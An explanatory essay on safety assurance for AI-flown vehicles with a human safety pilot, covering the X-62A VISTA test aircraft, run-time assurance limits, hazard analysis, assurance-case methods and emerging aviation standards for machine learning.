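# Assuring AI-controlled vehicles in which a human can take over

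## What the arrangement is and why it is hard to assure

The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. On some flights, an agent works the controls instead of either person on board. An agent is machine-learned software that decides the aircraft's movements. Automatic limits disconnect the agent if the aircraft comes too close to the edge of safe flight. A safety pilot monitors the agent and the limits, and can take back control at any moment. The override is this power to take control, together with the device that does it.

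Other aircraft and some cars now operate this way. Assurance means justifying the claim that the risks of such a vehicle are acceptable. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying in the US, acknowledged that the industry had no settled method of doing this for AI.

According to the magazine Aerospace America, two-person crews took the X-62A off by hand in autumn 2025, picked a scenario and an agent on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then flew the jet to escape a simulated missile. When it had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded the safety parameters, the crew took the controls and set up the next run. Most of the manoeuvres were ones a fighter pilot would expect. But one agent turned left by banking right and pushing, where a pilot would bank left and pull, and the crew floated out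 of their seats.

### An aircraft built to imitate other aircraft

The X-62A was imitating other aircraft long before anyone put AI in it. It first flew in April 1992 as the NF-16D VISTA, short for Variable Stability In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft. Its simulation computers take the pilot's inputs, calculate how another aircraft would respond, and move the F-16's control surfaces so that the jet responds that way. *VISTA* (Thurling and Landers, 2001), a briefing from the Test Pilot School and its contractor, lists the aircraft it had imitated. In 1996 these included an Indian light combat aircraft and the F-22 on landing approaches with a simulated engine failure. In 1998 it imitated the X-38, an uncrewed NASA prototype. It also carried an experimental controller that had to adapt in flight to the simulated loss of half its horizontal tail.

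It has also been used for teaching. William Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that almost a thousand students and staff had used it to practise on aircraft with dangerously poor flying qualities (Casem, 2021, *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A, paves way for Skyborg autonomous flight tests*).

An aircraft that is deliberately made to fly badly needs a reliable way to return to flying well. In VISTA, the visiting pilot sat in front with few duties, while the pilot in command sat behind with all the primary controls. The seating has apparently varied, since the 2025 flights kept the pilot in the back but one Air Force design puts the safety pilot in front. Thurling and Landers described the simulation computers as "not safety of flight critical", and engineers could change the software and be ready to fly in under an hour. They listed reduced verification as one of the advantages. Errors in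 the experimental software were tolerable because the safety of the flight depended on the pilot and the ordinary F-16 on which VISTA was built.

The Air Force renamed the aircraft X-62A in June 2021, during an upgrade that replaced the simulation system and added the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), a module through which an agent can fly the jet. The team did not change the safety trips, which are automatic cut-offs tied to more than 200 limits. The Air Current traces them to the late 1990s. The agent was therefore added as another unproven controller in an aircraft designed to carry them.

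### The chain of command

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed public account of who commands whom. It describes "Have Leash", a flight test its designers called hypothetical, in which an agent flying the X-62A or a Learjet would join formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The table condenses the paper's list of every signal on board.

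| Link | Receives | Sends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and radio links | The aircraft's own motion; position reports from other aircraft | The state of both aircraft, to every link below |
| Agent | Those reports | The pitch, roll, yaw and speed it would command |
| Run-time assurance | The agent's command and the same reports | The same command if it is safe, otherwise the closest safe one; an error signal if it cannot protect the aircraft |
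| Envelope monitor and control selector, leading to the aircraft's own flight controls | The filtered command, the aircraft's state, the safety pilot's command and any request to switch | One command, either the filtered one or the pilot's |
| Safety pilot | The view outside, the reports, and the status of the agent and the automatic limits | A request to switch, and stick and throttle commands |

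The agent, the run-time assurance and the envelope monitor all use the same position reports, so one bad report could mislead all three. Hobbs and colleagues therefore required both aircraft to check values for plausibility and flag the bad ones. The safety pilot has a separate source of information, since the pilot is supposed to keep the lead aircraft in sight. Sensing recently became a harder test because agents moved from simulated target data to real sensors. In flights that EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* places in April 2026, an agent steered using an infrared sensor that tracked a real jet. It flew 27 intercepts, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

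The agent gives fairly high-level commands. In a simulated X-62A described in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), these are a throttle setting, a roll rate and a load factor, which is the lift on the aircraft as a multiple of its weight (the "g" a pilot feels). Run-time assurance, which is simpler software that engineers can check, inspects these commands before they go further.

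*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the X-62A carried out a human pilot's commands during flights of a run-time assurance system in September 2024. SACS turned each load-factor command into a pitch rate, while roll-rate commands needed no conversion. Lower layers of software then calculated how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder. Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022) explains that the experimental system runs alongside the F-16's original flight control computer, which stays on the aircraft. When the experimental system is disconnected, the jet handles like an F-16 again.

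The override comes last in the table but has the highest authority on board. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, stresses that safety pilots can disengage the AI independently, meaning independently of the agent. In the Have Leash design the pilot's request still travels through the envelope monitor to the selector, so the override relies on some of the same equipment as the automatic limits. The selector also hands control to the pilot if the run-time assurance develops a fault, and the monitor does so if the aircraft breaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues class the safety pilot as a third run-time assurance system, the only one of the three that is not deterministic.

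### Reinforcement learning

Engineers usually train agents like these by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and reward. At each time step the agent receives the state of its surroundings, such as the positions and speeds of the aircraft, and returns an action. A simulator then computes the new state and a reward, a number that the engineers have set high for what they want and low for what they do not. The rule that maps states to actions is called the policy. Hobbs and colleagues assume a method in which the policy is a neural network, which has many adjustable numbers called weights, and a second network estimates how much reward to expect. Over thousands to millions of simulated interactions, training shifts the policy's weights towards actions that earn more reward than the second network predicted.

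A control engineer would recognise most of this. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, equate the agent with a controller, the policy with a control law, and the reward with a cost function with the sign reversed. The practical difference is that in reinforcement learning the engineers don't write the control law directly. They choose the reward, the simulator and the conditions that end a run, and training produces the policy.

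The AI is also trained in a simulator but has to work in the air. For the 2025 missile flights, engineers randomly varied the simulated physics, hoping that the real aircraft would fall within the range, and moved the best agents to more realistic simulators before flight. The participants judged that the agents had transferred successfully to the real aircraft. After the X-62A's first AI flights, though, DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, reported some differences from simulation, which its programme manager said were to be expected.

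### Why the usual proof fails

Designers of conventional aviation software start from what the aircraft must do, derive written requirements for each system and then for each component, and show at every level that the lower requirements cover the higher ones. Each piece of code traces to one of these requirements. If the aircraft must stay above 5,000 feet, for example, an inspector can find the lines of code that compare altitude with 5,000 and the tests that exercise them. A neural network has no such lines, because altitude is one input among many and its influence is spread over weights that also serve the network's other purposes.

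The FAA says that learning breaks the trail linking a system's requirements to its implementation. Designers can still use ordinary methods to show that the chip and the code calculate the network correctly, but they cannot show from the weights that a correctly calculated network does what the aircraft needs. Failure analysis is also harder, because it begins with a list of the ways a component can go wrong, and the FAA warns that a network's odd behaviour may not be identifiable in advance.

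The FAA separates learned AI, which engineers freeze before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. It treats learned AI as fixed and deterministic. A frozen network gives the same output for the same input unless its designers add an element of chance, but its behaviour can still lack an explanation that an inspector could check. Non-determinism, which people such as Kohler often blame for the difficulty, is therefore at best part of it. Learning AI is harder to assure because no one can approve each version, and the FAA regards it as a research topic.

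Testing alone cannot fill the gap to the standard required of an airliner. Hobbs and Li put the civil requirement for avionics at around 10⁻⁹, conventionally read as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If a fleet flies *n* hours without a catastrophe, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ would therefore take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously, and a significant software change would cast doubt on whether the earlier hours still counted. Experimental flights do not have to meet that figure. The FAA accepts a lower level of safety for them and recommends using them to gain experience first.

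Hobbs and Li consider run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers. The network stays a black box, and a checker whose workings are fully known corrects its output, so the proof is for the checker instead of the network. The idea is attractive, but the checker covers only hazards that someone has written down as a limit.

Aviation rules and standards for AI are still incomplete. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the FAA, found that existing certification standards "may not be adequate" for AI. EUROCAE, the standards body behind *WG-114*, aimed to publish a machine-learning standard for aircraft equipment by the end of 2026. Europe's first aviation AI rules were still a proposal in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in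 the Cockpit*.

### Where the human stands

A human is "in the loop" if the system takes no action until a person approves it, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. Hobbs and Li think being in the loop suits decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a route, and being on the loop suits decisions that come too fast for a person to approve one by one. Flying a dogfight clearly involves the second kind of decision. The same crew can hold both positions. In the 2025 flights, they were in the loop when they chose an agent and pressed "go", and on the loop from then on. Writers also use the terms inconsistently. Singletary and colleagues, for example, use "in the loop" for a pilot who was flying the aircraft by hand while software filtered the commands. People disagree about whether being on the loop gives people meaningful human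 control, in the sense that they truly govern and answer for what the system does.

It matters at least as much what sort of vehicle the human is sitting in.

- **Test aircraft with a safety pilot.** The X-62A is one. Another is the group of standard F-16s in the VENOM programme, in which, as DARPA (2026) describes it, the pilot changes between human and AI control with a switch. The pilot is a professional with a plan for each run, and the team chooses the operating conditions. Have Leash allowed only daylight, clear weather and a fixed band of altitude, and if a stranger's aircraft came close the safety pilot was to take over.
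- **Products sold with a supervising driver or pilot.** A car that steers itself while its owner watches the road belongs here. The maker chooses neither the person nor the weather, and the supervision goes on for years.
- **Vehicles whose onboard human has been removed.** Driverless taxis are the familiar case. In the air, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft* reports that algorithms first flown on the X-62A went on to fly the XQ-58A Valkyrie, which has no cockpit. Someone may still supervise from a distance, over a radio link that can fail.

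Evidence from one kind of arrangement does not directly apply to another. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the X-62A's dogfights. That is encouraging evidence about the agent and the automatic limits together, in conditions the team had picked, but much weaker evidence about a vehicle with a distracted owner or nobody on board.

Assuring any such vehicle requires asking how much of its safety comes from the agent, how much from the automatic limits, and how much from the human. The answer can differ between hazards within a single flight. In Have Leash, the run-time assurance guards against collision, with the safety pilot as backup, and the envelope monitor guards against excessive speed or load. But no automatic limit keeps the aircraft from lingering in the lead aircraft's jet wash, the turbulent air behind it, which can cause a loss of control.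 The designers trained the agent to prefer avoiding the jet wash and otherwise relied on the safety pilot's judgement. Without the pilot, someone would have to either write a new automatic limit or find evidence that the agent reliably stays clear. Hobbs and colleagues intended to use their list of hazards in an assurance case, a written argument in which each such point has to be settled.

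## The assurance case: the written argument that the vehicle is safe enough

In an assurance case, a developer argues step by step that a vehicle is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions, and gives evidence for each step. Engineers also call it a safety case, and regulators in several industries require one before they approve a system. With only the test reports, reviewers would have to guess what each test was supposed to prove and whether anyone had looked at the gaps between them.

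### Claims, context and evidence

Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), as a tree of labelled shapes. The main claim, called a goal, goes in a rectangle at the top. Rounded boxes beside it hold the context, meaning the conditions under which the claim applies. A parallelogram underneath holds the strategy, which is the writer's reason for splitting the claim in a particular way. The sub-claims go below that, also in rectangles. The writer keeps splitting claims until evidence can directly support each remaining one. The evidence goes in circles at the bottom.

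*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a case like this for SimLingo, a research system that drives using a camera and accepts instructions in ordinary language. The case's main claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. The context boxes specify that it runs in a driving simulator called CARLA, among vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. The argument therefore covers SimLingo's safety only in the simulator, not on real streets.

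Yu and colleagues then argue that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and follows safe ones, and they split both claims by driving situation, such as overtaking, reversing or crossing an intersection. Their hazard analysis lists nine situations. If it missed an important tenth, the argument tree would have no branch for it, and nothing in the tree would show the omission.

The strategy box deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the argument fails if every sub-claim could be true while the main claim was false, however good the evidence is. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes another common layout, Claims–Arguments–Evidence, which includes the same step in its name. The "argument" is the rule that entitles a reader to move from the evidence to the claim.

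### Finding the hazards

The sub-claims usually come from a hazard analysis. Hobbs and colleagues carried one out for Have Leash, the hypothetical test in which an agent joins formation with a crewed lead aircraft. They used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure of control. This includes accidents in which nothing breaks, such as one caused by a component sending a speed in feet per second to another that reads it as knots.

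They started with the losses they wanted to prevent, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft, and listed six hazards that could lead to them. Two of the six concern lost data and unfinished tests. The others are coming too close to another aircraft or the ground, losing control, leaving the permitted airspace, and manoeuvring violently enough to hurt the pilot or damage the aircraft. They then drew the chain of command and went through its signals one at a time. In STPA a control action can be unsafe in four ways:

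- The controller gives a command in a situation where the command is dangerous.
- The controller fails to give a command that the situation requires.
- The command comes too early or too late.
- The controller holds a continuous command for too long, or lets go of it too soon.

The safety pilot is one of the controllers, so Hobbs and colleagues asked the same questions about the pilot's commands. This is a condensed version of what they wrote.

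| What goes wrong | How it could happen | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot's command brings the two aircraft too close | The pilot has lost sight of the lead | Keep the lead in sight, or intervene once it has been out of sight long enough to risk a collision |
| The pilot's command never arrives | A fault blocks it on the way to the control selector | Give the signal redundant paths, probably two to four |
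| The pilot takes over too late | The pilot is distracted or cannot see the lead | End the test on becoming distracted, or if the lead stays out of sight too long |
| The pilot takes over too early | The pilot doesn't know the automatic limits well and interrupts an agent that is still safe | Go through the limits in the briefing before every test |

They also set requirements for the equipment. The control selector should default to the safety pilot if it develops a fault. The run-time assurance must be able to prevent collisions everywhere inside the limits that the envelope monitor enforces. Otherwise the monitor could allow the flight to continue in a state where the run-time assurance no longer worked.

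Each requirement can become a sub-claim in the assurance case, but the sub-claims are not fully independent. For example, the pilot can keep the lead in sight only if the agent flies the aircraft where the lead is visible. Hobbs and colleagues therefore wanted the agent to stay level with or below the lead whenever the two aircraft were within 500 feet of each other horizontally. This was one of their "soft" constraints, which they proposed to encourage in training but not to enforce with an automatic limit. Evidence that the pilot can keep the lead in sight would therefore have to include evidence about how the agent flies.

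The analysis also changed the design before anyone had built it. It showed that the diagram lacked several feedback signals, and that before each test point the system should check whether the aircraft was starting far enough from the lead aircraft and the airspace boundary for the run-time assurance to protect it. Hobbs and colleagues describe the requirements as early work that others might reasonably replace.

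### A worked example

William Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, was a safety pilot in the X-62A's dogfighting programme. He told The Air Current that all its flight tests had been "low risk", which he defined as "no greater than just normally flying an F-16". The Air Force has not published the safety file behind that judgement. The example below illustrates how someone might argue for it, using an invented test point in which an agent flies the X-62A against one crewed F-16.

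- **Main claim:** during this test point, the risk to people and property is no greater than in normal F-16 flying.
- **Context:** one frozen version of the agent; daylight and clear weather; an agreed band of altitude over the test range; a briefed pilot in the other aircraft; a trained safety pilot in the X-62A.
- **Context:** "normal F-16 flying" means a training flight in which two crewed F-16s practise the same kind of manoeuvre.
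- **Strategy:** take the ordinary risks of an F-16 as given, and argue about whatever the agent adds.

| Sub-claim | Depends mainly on | Evidence a reviewer might ask for | Why it might still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot overstress the aircraft or make it lose control | Automatic limits (the safety trips) | Tests in which engineers deliberately provoke the trips; the trips' record since the 1990s | An agent might reach several limits at once, or reach them faster than earlier controllers did |
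| The two aircraft stay apart | Automatic limits (run-time assurance), with the safety pilot as backup | Flights against a simulated opponent before a real one | The opponent's position report is wrong while the pilot has lost sight of it |
| After a safety trip, the pilot can recover the aircraft | Safety pilot | Timed recoveries from the worst attitude and lowest altitude that the plan allows | The manoeuvre before the trip has disoriented the pilot |
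| The X-62A does not linger in the other aircraft's jet wash | Agent, with the safety pilot as backup | Time spent in the jet wash over many simulated runs, then in flight | The simulator's model of the jet wash is too simple |

Have Leash has the last weakness. Its designers modelled the jet wash as a zone extending 50 feet around the lead aircraft's path over the previous 60 seconds, and acknowledged that this was an oversimplification.

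Only the jet wash branch depends mainly on the agent. Gray could therefore call the agents "completely unproven robots" and still consider the flights low risk. This is convenient for a research aircraft that flies many different agents, because a case that depended on the merits of a particular agent would need new evidence every time the engineers trained another one. The drawback is that the argument supports a claim about a flight with these limits and this pilot, and hardly any claim about the agent itself.

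The recovery branch depends entirely on the pilot, and Gray's account suggests why it needs its own evidence. He said that after a safety trip, things still look as if they are getting worse before they slowly improve. A pilot who had never experienced this might react badly.

The choice of baseline also matters. If the writer had chosen a quiet cross-country flight as "normal", the mock combat might have made the claim false even without the agent. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often argue that an AI system is no worse than some baseline, which nobody may ever have formally certified. The F-16 is a better baseline than most because the Air Force has decades of accident records for it. Read strictly, however, "no greater than" allows added risk only if the test precautions remove at least as much. Gray presumably meant that the added risk was too small to matter, and an assurance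 case would have to specify how small that is.

Some invented numbers show how the layers combine. For a single hazard, the added risk per test point is

added risk = *a* × *l* × *h*

where *a* is the chance that the agent creates the dangerous situation, *l* is the chance that the automatic limits then fail to deal with it, and *h* is the chance that the pilot also fails. If *a* is 1 in 10, *l* is 1 in 1,000 and *h* is 1 in 10, the added risk is 1 in 100,000. If there is no evidence about the pilot, a cautious reviewer would set *h* to 1, and the result is ten times worse.

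Even good evidence about the pilot can mislead, because *h* describes the pilot's performance only in cases where the limits have already failed. By then the aircraft may be very close together, and a pilot who catches nine out of ten ordinary problems might catch far fewer problems in these cases.

### Building a case for the learned part

The jet wash branch needs evidence about learned behaviour, and the developers of a vehicle with weaker limits would need much more of it. Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method for producing that evidence while the developers build the model. It has six stages:

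1. **Scoping.** The team takes the safety requirements from the hazard analysis of the whole system and decides which of them the learned component must meet.
2. **Requirements.** It translates these into terms that engineers can train and test against, such as how often a detector may miss an object.
3. **Data.** It specifies what data the model needs and justifies the choice. The data should be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete.
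4. **Learning.** It trains candidate models, tests them and picks one.
5. **Verification.** It checks the chosen model against the requirements, using tests, mathematical analysis or both.
6. **Deployment.** It puts the model into the whole system, tests it there and logs its errors.

At the end of each stage, the team fills in a ready-made argument pattern with the evidence it has gathered, so it builds the assurance case as it develops the model. A failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

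AMLAS was designed for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that come with the right answer. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no such examples, so *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method as AMLAS-RL. The data stage changes most, with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan replacing the datasets. The questions about data become questions about the simulator, such as whether it reproduces the real dynamics and covers the operating conditions. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it.

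The requirements also change, because it is hard to call a single movement of the controls safe or unsafe without knowing what comes next, whereas a single label on a photograph can be checked on its own. Imrie and colleagues therefore define safety over whole sequences of actions.

Their running example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. It must reach a destination before its energy runs out, while avoiding one obstacle and spending little time in eight unsafe zones. The agent receives 48 range readings and sets the speeds of the two wheels. Its reward rises as it gets closer to the goal. It receives a small penalty for each time step in an unsafe zone and a penalty a hundred times larger for a collision. The team set three requirements: a success rate of at least 60%, no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and a collision rate of at most 10%.

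| | Reached the goal | Average time steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own tests (1,000 runs) | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification, random starts (500 runs) | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification, starting near the obstacle (250 runs) | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Calculation from a simplified model of the vehicle | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed every test until the verification team started it close to the obstacle, where it missed the requirements for reaching the goal and for time in unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues concluded that the developers should return to the data stage and reconsider all three plans. The random tests gave no hint of a problem, so someone had to decide in advance to test near the obstacle.

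The example is meant to demonstrate a process, but a sceptical reviewer would question several parts of it. With 1,000 runs, a result of 60.2% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true success rate could easily be below 60%. With 250 runs the margin is about six points, so 57.6% isn't clear evidence of failure either. The requirement about unsafe zones appears to apply to every mission, but the team compared it with an average of 15.5, which is compatible with many missions going well over 20. The printed formulas for the simplified model also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so taken literally they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that this is only a slip in the write-up, but it is the kind of error that reviewers of a real case are there to catch.

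A larger limitation is that Imrie and colleagues assumed their simulator perfectly matched the vehicle's world, and they leave testing the method on a physical robot to future work. If the agent kept failing after deployment, one remedy they suggest is to override its unsafe actions with predefined safe ones. The safety argument would then depend on automatic limits rather than on the agent, as it did for the X-62A.

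### Where the civil standards stand

The most advanced drafts of civil aviation standards for learned software leave out reinforcement learning. The US body SAE International calls the main draft ARP6983, and its European partner EUROCAE calls it ED-324. According to a presentation by its committee, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only models that engineers train by supervised learning and freeze before use. It also goes no higher than development assurance level C, on a scale from E, for functions with no effect on safety, to A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

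The first issue would therefore not cover an agent that flew an airliner, because of how the agent learned and, unless something else protected the aircraft, because of how much harm it could do. It also excludes human factors, so it would not help anyone argue that the pilot could take over. In August 2025 the committee had around 1,800 comments to work through and hoped to publish the first issue in June 2026, then cover reinforcement learning in a second. The target for the first issue is now the end of 2026, and EUROCAE aims to publish a study in June 2027 of what reinforcement learning would require.

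The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its own requirements. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) summarises the objectives in EASA's guidance. Applicants need a measurable bound on how much worse the model may perform on inputs it was not trained on. They must also verify the model against written requirements and show that it stays stable throughout its operating conditions, including rare cases. EASA arranges this work in a W-shaped process, which adds steps for training and checking the model to the V-shaped process that aviation engineers already use.

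EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of its guidance in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with a remote human or no human. Under EASA's classification, an agent that flies while a pilot supervises would probably be Level 2, in which the AI acts automatically under human oversight.

Binding rules are further behind. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to come later. The same article reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. In September 2026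 AVweb reported that EASA was moving towards such requirements.

One kind of learned software already fits these demands quite well. Christensen and colleagues studied neural networks that compress the huge tables a collision-avoidance system uses to choose which way a pilot should turn or climb. The table is the specification, so they could check a network against every entry. The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and a small extra table stored the correct answers for the rest. The network and extra table together were correct at every point in the original table, although an encounter in flight can fall between points. An earlier study set out a certification argument for such a system in GSN.

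Nobody has a table of correct moves for a dogfight, which is partly why engineers train an agent instead. They therefore can't argue in the assurance case that the agent matches such a table, and have to rely on tests and on the safeguards around the agent.

### How assurance cases go wrong

The people who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed, and tend to notice the evidence that supports it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its recent safety case had missed the danger. The official review found that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had been flying for decades.

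One response is to search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false even though the evidence for it looks good. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a small drone's battery has enough charge to complete the flight. The defeater is "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated". The final column of the illustrative F-16 table lists defeaters.

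Gohar and colleagues sorted published defeaters into seven categories that reviewers can use as a checklist. Some are errors of logic, such as concluding that a battery is healthy because nobody has recorded a fault. Others concern operating conditions that change, or evidence that measures the wrong thing, as the average time in unsafe zones arguably did. The checklist is probably incomplete, because Gohar and colleagues found only six published safety arguments with defeaters, in ten papers. A reviewer can also work through a checklist without looking hard for problems. Giving the search to people who did not write the case, as AMLAS-RL does with its verification plan, addresses the bias more directly.

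A subtler weakness is citing the human as a backup without further argument. For errors in the run-time assurance's calculations, one Have Leash requirement allows the designers to duplicate the calculation, "and / or" check its results for plausibility, "and / or" have the safety pilot ready to take control. Read literally, a ready pilot is enough. Hobbs and colleagues also assume that the pilots or the ground crew will notice if conditions depart from the plan, yet their own list of common causes of hazards includes a pilot who is distracted, overloaded, disoriented or unconscious from high g. The assumption may be reasonable for a short test with a professional crew and a control room, but a case for a longer or less closely watched operation could not rely on it.

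Relying on the human can also lower the standard that the software has to meet. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) works through a system that uses a camera to warn pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. The engineers rate loss of the warning as minor, partly because the pilots' own lookout is the main protection, and allow it once per thousand flight hours. After they divide that allowance among the parts of the system, the learned component is allowed to fail about twice in 10,000 flights. These figures follow correctly from the assumption that the pilots' lookout is the main protection, but that assumption would no longer hold if pilots came to trust the warning and looked out less, even with no change to the software.

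EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, says that placing a human in the loop "is not enough", and suggests asking applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. In an assurance case, this would mean making a separate sub-claim about the human, with its own evidence, ideally from trials in which the pilots or drivers do not know when the failure will come. How often people catch such failures has to be measured by experiment and cannot be inferred from their job title.

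It is uncertain whether assurance cases make systems safer. Few studies compare accident rates with and without them, partly because serious accidents are rare and partly because an industry that adopts assurance cases usually changes other things at the same time. Gohar and colleagues report that flawed cases have led to overconfidence and that investigators have partly attributed several aviation incidents to such cases. A flawed case may be worse than none if it persuades people to stop looking for problems.

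The evidence in favour of assurance cases is mostly about finding faults early. The Have Leash analysis exposed missing signals while the system was still a diagram, and the AMLAS-RL verification team found a weak spot that the developers' 1,000 runs had not revealed. Both benefits came from hazard analysis and targeted testing, which engineers could do without writing the argument down. The written argument adds a way for outsiders to see and challenge the developers' assumptions, so its value probably depends on whether anyone with the power to stop the flight reads it.

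## Automatic limits between the AI and the controls

Most of the illustrative F-16 argument depends on software between the agent and the control surfaces. Engineers call it run-time assurance because it protects the aircraft during operation, whereas ordinary certification is meant to establish before flight that a controller will work acceptably.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) gives designers an architecture for such limits. It offers run-time assurance as "an alternative to design-time assurance" for functions that are too complex to assure in the usual way. The practice also covers off-the-shelf products whose makers did not follow aerospace standards, so it is not specific to AI. The earlier title mentioned only uncrewed aircraft, while the 2021 title covers aircraft systems in general. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues,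 including engineers from the FAA and Boeing, explain the reasons for the revision.

### Predict, compare, then pass, alter or replace

Run-time assurance software repeats a short cycle throughout the flight. It reads the aircraft's state and the agent's proposed command, predicts the resulting path, and checks whether that path stays within a limit. If it does, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise the software alters or replaces the command.

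It has to predict because an aircraft can be inside every limit and already beyond saving. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is exactly at the minimum distance from its leader but closing too fast to stop. Or suppose a jet flies straight at an airspace boundary at 200 metres per second (about 390 knots) and then turns away in a level turn with 60 degrees of bank. The radius of the turn is

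*R* = *V*² / (*g* tan *φ*) = 200² / (9.81 × 1.73) ≈ 2,350 metres

where *V* is the speed, *g* is gravity and *φ* is the bank angle. Two kilometres from the boundary, the jet is still in permitted airspace, but this turn can no longer keep it there. Designers therefore work with a smaller region called the safe set. It contains only the states from which the controls can keep the aircraft within its limits from then on.

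Designs differ mainly in what they do near the edge of that set. Hobbs and colleagues divide them into three types.

| Design | What happens near a limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | A planned manoeuvre replaces the command, and control returns as soon as the danger has passed | Auto GCAS, which pulls fighters away from the ground |
| Latched | The replacement stays in charge until the aircraft meets a stated condition | The X-62A's safety trips, in effect |
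| Filtering | The software changes the command as little as it can | The collision avoidance planned for Have Leash |

A switching design is relatively easy to check because engineers can concentrate on one manoeuvre and the rule that triggers it. But if the agent repeats the same dangerous command each time it regains control, the aircraft may alternate between that command and the manoeuvre. Latching prevents this but ends whatever the agent was doing. A filter lets the agent continue, but the filter's output depends on the agent's command, so engineers have many more cases to verify.

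### The X-62A's safety trips

The X-62A's simulation system confines experiments to a small part of the F-16's flight envelope, which leaves the safety pilot some room to recover. When the aircraft approaches one of the 200-odd limits, the safety trip stabilises it before giving control to the safety pilot, according to The Air Current. Hobbs and colleagues class the trips as a switching design. In practice they behave more like a latch, since the agent does not regain control until the crew sets up another run.

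The trips need no information about the agent's reasoning, and they work the same way whether the controller is a neural network or a student's attempt at a conventional autopilot. So the team left them unchanged when it installed AI, a decision William Gray called "hugely important".

Keeping the trips unchanged was important because nearly everything above them kept changing. The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. That averages nearly 5,000 lines per flight, far too many for the line-by-line tracing that conventional certification requires. If the trips had also changed each time, every flight would have tested an unproven agent without a proven cut-off.

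Engineers can also accumulate evidence about a layer that does not change. Every trip since the late 1990s is evidence about the cut-off they still use, whereas retraining an agent makes much of its earlier record irrelevant. When something odd happens in flight, they can start by suspecting the new parts.

New supporting software carries its own risk. An uncrewed YFQ-42 fighter prototype crashed in April 2026 because of a glitch in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot, the aircraft maker's president said in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The comparison is loose, because an autopilot flies the aircraft and a safety trip only disconnects something. Still, a project that replaces its trusted lower layers while adding an agent takes on the risks of both changes.

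The X-62A's record still leaves some questions open, because engineers set the limits with other controllers in mind and the upgrade replaced the simulation computers around the trips. A reviewer would want to know whether the team deliberately triggered the trips again after the upgrade, and whether it did so at the roll and pull rates an agent uses.

A practical drawback is that each trip ends the run, so an agent meant to fight near the edge of the envelope may spend much of its flight time disconnected. Singletary and colleagues gave this as a reason for developing filters that let an aircraft operate along a limit without crossing it.

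### Filters and control barrier functions

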